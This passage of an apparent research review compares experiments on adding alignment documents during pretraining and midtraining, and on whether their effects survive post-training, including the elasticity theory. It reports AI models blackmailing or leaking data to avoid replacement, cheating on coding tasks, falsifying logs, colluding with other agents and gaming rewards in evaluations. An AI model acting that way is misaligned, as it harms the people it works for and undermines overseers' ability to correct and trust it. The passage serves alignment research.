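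The scenarios are a limited measure of disposition. A model picks one of two written options, and midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize it with the format. A model trained on thousands of documents in which an AI declines to deceive anyone may only have learned which option an AI is supposed to choose. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were not capable enough for tests in which an AI uses tools and acts over many steps.

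### The same reflections, early or late

Minder and colleagues came closer to moving a fixed amount of alignment data within pretraining. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and added short comments to about 10 per cent of the documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on the text so far, based on a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and half from harmless ones.

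The reflections average 53 tokens and total about 2.7 billion, or 0.55 per cent of the training data. Each one follows a special marker that also introduces the assistant's replies in post-training. The model cannot use a reflection when predicting the rest of the document, so it learns to produce reflections without learning that ordinary web pages contain them.

One model had reflections throughout pretraining. A second had them only in the final stage, when the learning rate fell to zero, and a third had them at both times. Two other models had no reflections, and one of these was also trained without the harmful documents. Every model then had the same post-training, on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant expresses the values in the constitution.

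The timing had different effects on values and on refusals:

| Test | Reflections throughout | Reflections only late |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the option that fits the constitution | Clearly better than no reflections | Little better than no reflections |
| Avoiding risky choices in unfamiliar dilemmas | 18 percentage points better than no reflections | No better than no reflections |
| Resisting attempts to obtain harmful help | Better than no reflections | As good as throughout, or better |

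Each question in the first test has four options that all seem reasonable at first. One is about how to persuade more households to join a composting scheme. The right choice is to publish the real figures on landfill and let people decide, because the constitution forbids manipulation. The wrong choices include enrolling everyone automatically and shaming households whose neighbours already take part. On the hardest questions, the model trained on reflections throughout pretraining scored about 14 points higher than the model trained on them late in pretraining.

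The dilemmas come from an existing benchmark that the training data did not target. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. The models trained on reflections from the start generally gave truthfulness and justice the highest priority, while the others favoured learning and creativity.

These small models nearly always picked whichever answer letter came first, so the researchers showed each four-option question in four different orders:

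score of an option = sum of the log-probabilities of its letter across the four orders

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. This removes the bias towards the first letter, but the result is still a preference between written options. Minder and colleagues used probabilities because their models often hedged or refused to choose when writing freely.

Late reflections were sufficient for resisting harmful requests. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure strengthens the refusals learned in post-training, citing Bergsma and colleagues' work on recency. They therefore accept something like the argument for late placement for refusals, but not for values.

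Several other tests support this division. When the researchers removed the direction in the model's internal activity that controls refusals, every model became easy to exploit, but those with early reflections still scored highest on values. More safety examples in post-training improved resistance to harmful requests but hardly changed the value scores. Further training on chemistry raised compliance with plain harmful requests from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, regardless of when the reflections appeared in training. It also lowered every model's value scores, though models with early reflections still scored highest.

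### How far timing explains the difference

The late model's poor value scores are evidence against the second step of the argument from recency. If values depended mainly on how directly the reflections had shaped the final parameters, as the usual account of retention implies, the late model should have done at least as well. The late stage lasted 72,895 steps, and with the published learning rate and weight decay, its updates account for about half of the total weight in the final parameters. An update from the first tenth of the run keeps less than 2 per cent of its original share.

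The model trained with reflections throughout and the model given them late differed in more than timing. The first learned to predict each document and its reflection together. The second trained on each document earlier in the run, and when the document reappeared with a reflection, only the reflection counted towards the loss. The late stage also took nearly three times as many steps as the stage it replaced, because each sequence held a single document and a lot of padding.

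The difference in what counted towards the loss could matter a great deal. In tests on 1.7-billion-parameter models, Minder and colleagues kept the reflections throughout pretraining but stopped the model learning from the text of the harmful documents. The model's score on the constitution questions fell almost to the level of a model without reflections. The comparison with the late version is imperfect because the late model had learned from those documents earlier in training. Still, models may acquire the values by learning a text and the reflection on it together, and a late stage that did this might work much better than the one they tested.

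The early advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training answers written in the same reflective style as the comments in pretraining. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers used the original answers to the same prompts. A developer who adds reflections from the start but uses a standard post-training dataset may therefore see little improvement in the model's choices.

The benefit of starting early may also depend on scale. On the dilemmas, models trained with reflections throughout scored higher than models given them late. The gap was about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that small experiments underestimate the value of starting early. The comparison covers only two sizes, with a single run for each version,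 so the trend could easily change in larger models.

The three experiments differ in what they held fixed, which limits how directly their results can be compared.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Amount of alignment data | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | Start at 0, 20 or 60%, or never | Model size, total tokens, post-training | More with an earlier start | Whether a delayed start can do better with less data |
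| Tice and colleagues | Throughout, midtraining only or final stage only | Model size, post-training | About ten times as much in the throughout version | Whether a small late dose can match a large one spread over the run |
| Minder and colleagues | Throughout, late only or both | Model size, post-training, the reflections themselves | The same for throughout and late only; double for both | Whether the same reflections have different effects, though the late stage also differed in length and in what counted towards the loss |

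The clearest conflict is between the second and third rows. Tice and colleagues found that late data greatly improved a model's choices in dilemmas, while Minder and colleagues found that it made no difference. A likely reason is that they used different kinds of data. Tice and colleagues' documents show AIs making the same sort of choice that the test asks about, so a model can learn the answer fairly directly. Minder and colleagues' reflections are comments on web pages, so a model has to turn an opinion about someone else's text into a decision of its own, which may take longer exposure in more varied contexts.

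Other researchers are studying how the form of the data affects generalisation. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), for example, compares synthetic documents in favour of animals with questions and answers of similar content, on the hypothesis that documents produce values that generalise better. Swapping the datasets could test the explanation given here, with accounts of well-behaved AIs used in Minder and colleagues' schedule and reflections used in Tice and colleagues' schedule.

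In all three groups' experiments, alignment data that was introduced early also continued to the end of the run. The experiments can therefore show whether adding early exposure helps, but not whether a disposition learned in the first part of pretraining would survive hundreds of billions of tokens without reinforcement. Wei and colleagues ran that kind of test for memorisation in Hubble, by confining texts to one quarter of the run. An equivalent test for values would train one model on reflections only in the first quarter and another on the same reflections only in the last quarter, with the same loss and learning rate for both.

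## Whether the effects of alignment data survive later training

All of post-training comes after even the last documents in midtraining. For the 7B K2-Horizon model, post-training included another 250 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, as well as reinforcement learning. The sets of alignment documents that researchers have tested in midtraining are hundreds of times smaller than that fine-tuning data.

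Most of this later training has little to do with values. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code rewards correct answers, not the conduct that the documents described. Later training can still accidentally damage that conduct. Sam and colleagues found that one pass of training on school mathematics problems made their instruction-tuned models much easier to misuse.

If a model trained on alignment documents behaves no better after post-training than one trained without them, later training may have erased the effect, or the documents may never have affected the model's behaviour in the kind of situation being tested. Erasure would give a developer reason to change when the model trains on the documents or how many it trains on, while a failure to generalise would be a reason to write different documents.

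### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

Tice and colleagues found that accounts of well-behaved AIs still had a large effect after post-training, but their models did not go through the long reinforcement learning used to produce modern reasoning models. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and eight colleagues tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models.

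The researchers took a model that had finished ordinary pretraining and made three versions. They trained the first on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AIs that choose the aligned action, and the second on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action. The third got no extra documents. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so it could not mask or amplify the effect of the documents. The versions ended up about equally capable.

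The version trained on accounts of misaligned AIs is a useful control because its documents cover the same subject in the same formats as the aligned version's. Any difference between the two versions should therefore come from how the AIs in the documents behave.

On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice scenarios, the aligned version did best of the three and the misaligned version worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook scenarios, which resemble the documents slightly less. All three versions chose the aligned option much more often than Tice and colleagues' models had.

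The researchers then ran seven tests in a chat format. One measured compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and another tested for deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic. The aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same on five of the seven. The aligned version did better on a scenario testing whether the model would blackmail someone, and the misaligned version did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. On every test, both scored at least as well as the version with no extra documents.

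This last result suggests that the subject of the documents mattered more than how the AI in them behaved. OpenAI's researchers propose that training on documents about alignment failures makes the topic more prominent in the model, whether the AI in the story commits or avoids those failures. They suggest the model may then learn good conduct more easily during reinforcement learning. Scores on all the chat tests except blackmail rose over the course of reinforcement learning, even though none of it targeted safety.

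In the agentic tests, the model either did tasks where it could secretly break rules or faced coding problems it could pass only by cheating. The three versions were indistinguishable on average. The aligned version was the best at avoiding falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, but the worst at a task about verifying a long document.

The effect on questions close to the documents was still there at the end, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning erased everything. Poor generalisation explains the weak results elsewhere at least as well as erasure does. With one run per version, small differences on individual tests mean little.

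The researchers call the work preliminary. They tried only one kind of document, and 340 million tokens may be too few. They chose midtraining because it is less risky for a developer to try than a change to pretraining. They suggest that the effects might survive reinforcement learning better if the documents were inserted earlier. They also warn that such documents might teach a model to recognise tests rather than to behave well.

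Tice and colleagues tracked their base models through midtraining and found that misalignment on the multiple-choice questions usually reached its final level fairly early in the stage, so the amount of data was probably not the main limit on those results. Shaping behavior in long agentic tasks might require more data, or a different kind.

### Documents that explain the reasons for later training

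Fine-tuning examples show a model what to do but often leave the reason open. An assistant that says it prefers cream cheese to Brie might value affordable things, or American things, or might just have opinions about cheese. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used midtraining documents to settle which lesson a model draws from such examples. (This work comes from Anthropic and its fellows programme, and its Li is not the one who led the work on Index-1.9B.)

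The method starts from a model spec, a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave and why. A language model generates varied texts about the spec, and the target model trains on them before alignment fine-tuning on example conversations.

The researchers wrote two specs that justified the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by attachment to American culture. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Control models trained on the documents and given general instruction tuning, but not the cheese conversations, showed their spec's values less strongly.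 The result held across four repetitions of the training.

The researchers then tested agentic misalignment. In this test, a model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential information. The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model should be wary of reasoning that the end justifies the means. The fine-tuning data were simple conversations with no tools and no threat to the model.

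| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Combining the documents with fine-tuning worked much better than either alone. With 41 million tokens of the documents, Qwen2.5-32B also needed about a fortieth as many fine-tuning examples to reach the same result.

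Li and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Combining the documents with fine-tuning worked better than fine-tuning alone at every size. On Qwen3-32B, however, fine-tuning with written reasoning did nearly as well at the largest sizes, where both methods brought misalignment so close to zero that the test was too easy to separate them. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit of the documents might not survive commercial-scale reasoning training, the kind OpenAI used.

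The content of the spec mattered too. Some models trained on a spec containing only rules reinterpreted those rules to justify harmful actions, which Qwen2.5-32B did in 20 per cent of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced this rate to 2 per cent, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length reduced it to 12 per cent.

The reductions were large, but these experiments provide limited evidence about whether the effects survive later training. The Qwen models were trained on the documents after ordinary post-training, and the only training that followed taught the same spec. The documents therefore influenced what the models learned from that later training, but the experiments did not test whether the effects would survive training on something else.

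### What ordinary fine-tuning left in place

A larger test used Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have. Researchers added synthetic texts about the constitution to the midtraining of a 120-billion-parameter base model. They trained each version on either 137 million tokens of plain documents or 258 million tokens of documents that included explicit reasoning, mixed evenly with good pretraining data. They trained a control model on the pretraining data alone.

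The researchers tested every version after midtraining, after instruction tuning, and again after fine-tuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems. At all three points, the models trained on documents about the constitution blackmailed less often than the control, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points. They also answered safety questions better each time, including questions unlike those in the documents. General ability did not decline. All the models, including the control, blackmailed more after instruction tuning than before.

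Other advantages appeared after midtraining but disappeared after instruction tuning. The models no longer did better than the control when a user pressed them over two turns, when two of their values conflicted, or when the test compared their answers with and without monitoring. The researchers suggest that the documents change what a model does by default but do not help it resist pressure within a conversation. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the blackmail result, since a model facing replacement is also under pressure.

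The study is a limited test of whether the effects survive later training, because its instruction tuning was far smaller than the largest open post-training runs and it included no reinforcement learning. It also had no version that received the same content during fine-tuning instead of midtraining, so it shows that the documents helped, but not that they helped more in midtraining than they would have in fine-tuning.

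In a smaller experiment, the effect of the documents disappeared almost completely. *Alignment midtraining for animals* compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already had full post-training. One was trained on about 2,500 synthetic reports and policy papers that favoured animal welfare, and the other on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A judging model scored their responses to 26 scenarios about animals.

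| Unrelated instruction examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The advantage fell from 36 points to 6 and then to almost nothing. The scores converged at the end partly because the second group's score rose, but the model trained on documents also lost 29 points after the first 2,500 examples. The comparison between formats is uneven, because that model had trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other on 0.19 million. However, its 29-point drop does not depend on that comparison.

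Some effects of the animal documents survived the later training. In a separate comparison, models trained on these documents also showed more compassion towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned humans. This difference was still significant after instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning from a general reward model did not reduce compassion towards animals the way supervised fine-tuning did.

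The paper suggests that order might explain why its results conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who inserted documents before post-training rather than after it. This is possible, because an instruction-tuned model already has an established way of answering questions, and a few thousand more examples might restore it. But the Qwen models in Li and colleagues' experiment had also been through post-training, and the effect of the documents on them grew after fine-tuning. The subject of the fine-tuning may therefore matter as much as the order.

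### What developers have said about their practice

Anthropic has described the most extensive use of such documents in commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has applied the study's techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. These include training, before reinforcement learning, on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably.

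The work began after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in the agentic misalignment test. The researchers concluded that this happened mainly because nearly all the safety data in post-training was ordinary conversation, so in agentic scenarios the model relied on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one test, misalignment was much higher when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had taught the model to associate good conduct with Claude and not with AIs in general.

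If that diagnosis is right, changing the model's expectations about AIs should help even when post-training stays the same. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow the constitution, then fine-tuned it on generic conversations. It was misaligned less often than a model that had not been trained on the stories, even though none of the stories concerned blackmail. A larger set of stories and documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

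Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the gains would last by training four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on documents about the constitution. Of these, one then had generic fine-tuning, one was trained on conversations about avoiding harm, and one on conversations about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout, and the researchers conclude that the documents and reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects.

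However, the researchers ran only the harmlessness part of their reinforcement learning. Their result shows that the benefit adds to that of good safety training, but they didn't test what would remain after a long period of training on mathematics and code alone, as OpenAI did. They also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to game its rewards if the training tasks encouraged it.

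Post-training data alone could also be very effective. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misalignment as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the test, and the model trained on the conversations did better on a broader assessment. The method needed a model to rewrite each answer to fit the constitution, and misalignment rose to 19 per cent without that step. A developer with a small budget might therefore gain as much from improving the fine-tuning data as from adding documents earlier in training.

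Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried the approach on Gemini 3 Flash and found it harder to use. The team trained the model on synthetic forum threads, emails and research papers that described Gemini as having certain good traits, then on conversations that displayed those traits. It tested the model in situations unlike the training data, such as a role-play in which a client tries to make the model endorse a delusion. The conversations helped in every test. The documents helped in most of them, and using both often helped more than using either alone.

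The team spent weeks without a positive result from midtraining and often damaged the model's general abilities. Results improved when it started from a pretrained checkpoint instead of one already trained to chat, and when it filtered out repetitive plots, such as a sceptic finally realising that Gemini was right. It did not test these changes separately.

Its early models could also name the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. In Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, models that recalled the constitution better tended to blackmail less. The findings are compatible if a model must know the values for this method to work, but knowing them isn't enough. In that case, a recall test can detect failed training but not confirm that training worked.

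A job description for OpenAI's pretraining safety team suggests that the company is also interested in earlier stages. The work includes curating data to improve "pretraining priors" and giving models safety signals earlier, but a job description shows what a company hopes to do rather than what goes into its models. Anthropic's account is much stronger evidence of actual practice, but it describes using the documents between pretraining and chat fine-tuning, so it is not a precedent for using them from the first token.

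### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Documents | Amount | Training afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AIs making good or bad choices | 340 million tokens | Reasoning training with no safety data | A difference on similar questions, little elsewhere |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen models | Explanations of a spec on self-preservation | 41 million | Conversations that follow the same spec | A large reduction in misaligned actions |
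| Constitutional midtraining, 120 billion parameters | Texts about Anthropic's constitution | 137 or 258 million | Instruction tuning, then mathematics | Less blackmail, no advantage under conversational pressure |
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | Reports favouring animal welfare | 5 million | 5,000 unrelated instruction examples | Almost no advantage on animal scenarios |

The amount of data does not explain this pattern, since the Qwen models improved greatly with about an eighth as many tokens as OpenAI used. Model size doesn't explain it either, because the same models in the 120-billion-parameter experiment showed both lasting and short-lived effects.

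The later training is a better candidate explanation. Documents had their largest lasting effects when the training that followed taught the same principles, as in Li and colleagues' experiments and Anthropic's. When the later training was neutral, the results ranged from a lasting reduction in blackmail to the loss of nearly the whole effect. Relying on the documents' effects to survive capability training is therefore riskier than following the documents with examples that teach the same principles.

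The documents also differed in type. OpenAI's described what fictional AIs did in particular situations and why, while the specs and the constitution gave general principles and presented them as the model's own. A model can apply a principle to a new situation more easily than it can apply an anecdote about another AI, but no experiment has compared the two types of document with the same later training.

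The tests also favour some methods over others. Results agree best on the blackmail scenario. The constitutional documents and Anthropic's stories both reduced blackmail, and it was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's aligned version clearly beat its misaligned one. If Anthropic's diagnosis is correct, a model treats this scenario as the start of a story about an AI under threat, so documents full of better-behaved AIs would change how the story continues. A coding problem with a chance to cheat doesn't present such a story, and what the model learned from rewards may matter more there. Good results on blackmail may therefore overstate how much these documents improve agentic conduct in general.

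### The elasticity argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a general theory of why later training undoes alignment. They argue that a fine-tuned model is elastic, like a stretched spring. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment, so further training tends to return the model to the behaviour that pretraining established.

The argument treats a language model as a method of compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, because likely tokens get short codes:

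length of the code in bits = sum over all tokens of −log₂(probability the model gave the token)

Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the total loss on the text. Training a model on several datasets therefore amounts to finding one code that compresses all of them, and the theory assumes that the model predicts continuations at the rate at which they occur in the pooled data:

pooled frequency = sum over datasets of (frequency in the dataset × size of the dataset) / total size

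A large dataset dominates this average, so the best shared code suits it well and suits a small one less well. Now suppose that a developer adds a little unrelated data. The theorem compares how quickly the model's compression of the two original datasets gets worse:

rate of decline on alignment data ≈ k × rate of decline on pretraining data

Here k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. It applies when k is large and the new data is much smaller than the alignment data. Ji and colleagues compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further:

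size of dataset × change in the model's distance from it = the same for every dataset

Distance here means KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's predictions differ from the frequencies in the data. With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 1 billion of alignment data, k, the ratio of the two, would be 10,000. Further training that raised the loss on pretraining text by a negligible 0.00001 would then raise the loss on the alignment data by about 0.1, ignoring the constant.

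### Evidence and objections

The researchers tested two consequences of the theory. The first, resistance, is that a model should move back towards its pretrained state more easily than away from it. They fine-tuned Llama models on instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, and saved three checkpoints during each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's responses, by between 0.0002 and 0.096.

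This is fairly weak evidence because the two losses are measured on different texts. If an earlier checkpoint writes more predictable responses than a later one, any model will have a lower loss on the earlier checkpoint's responses, whether or not that model is returning to an earlier state.

The other consequence is rebound, in which a more strongly aligned model reverts faster when later training opposes the alignment. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 unsafe or negative ones. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started with better scores but lost them faster and ended up with worse ones. Scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints trained on 3 trillion tokens rather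 than 2 trillion.

Starting higher could explain why the models with more positive training declined faster, but not why they finished lower. They may have become so familiar with the format of the task that they learned the opposite behaviour from fewer examples. The later training also pushed directly towards unsafe answers, so the experiment can't show that a model would revert during neutral training. Watts and colleagues found that longer pretraining leaves a model in a sharper region of the loss landscape, where any update does more damage. That would produce the same pattern in TinyLlama even if the pretraining data did not draw the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

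Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem rests on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and that they lacked the resources to test elasticity over the whole course of pretraining and alignment. The theory has a more basic weakness for studying data placement, because the pooled average accounts for the size of each dataset but not the order in which the model reads them. A model that behaved this way would give the same predictions whether it read the alignment data first, last or throughout, but the results on memorisation, mathematics and code all show that order affects real models' predictions.

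### What elasticity predicts about early alignment data

People often cite elasticity as a reason to put alignment data into pretraining. If a model tends to return to what pretraining taught it, then teaching it to behave well during pretraining would protect its values. Under the spring formula, increasing the alignment data from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens should mean that the same later training moves the model only about a hundredth as far from what that data taught it.

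It is less clear which data to count. By total volume, the trillions of other tokens in a modern pretraining run would far outweigh even 5 billion tokens of alignment data. But most web text has no bearing on what an AI should do when it discovers that it is about to be replaced. If only text about such situations counts, a few billion tokens could be most of the relevant data. Anthropic's account of models falling back on stories about AIs fits this narrower way of counting, which the theorem does not address.

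None of the experiments on midtraining documents tests the prediction, because they all added fairly small amounts of data after most or all of pretraining. Tice and colleagues' comparison comes closer, because the model trained on far more alignment data lost less of its improvement during post-training. This agrees with the theory, but the timing and concentration of the data differed as well as the amount. A proper test would keep the alignment data evenly spread, vary only its amount, and measure how much of the effect survives the same unrelated fine-tuning.

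Experiments that changed the timing of data while keeping the amount the same found a difference, although elasticity predicts none. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, models retained more of what they learned from music data after later training on chemistry if the music data had been moved into pretraining. Minder and colleagues' models got better value scores when reflections came early in training than when the same reflections came late. Elasticity therefore supports using a large amount of alignment data, but the case for using it early rests on these experiments.
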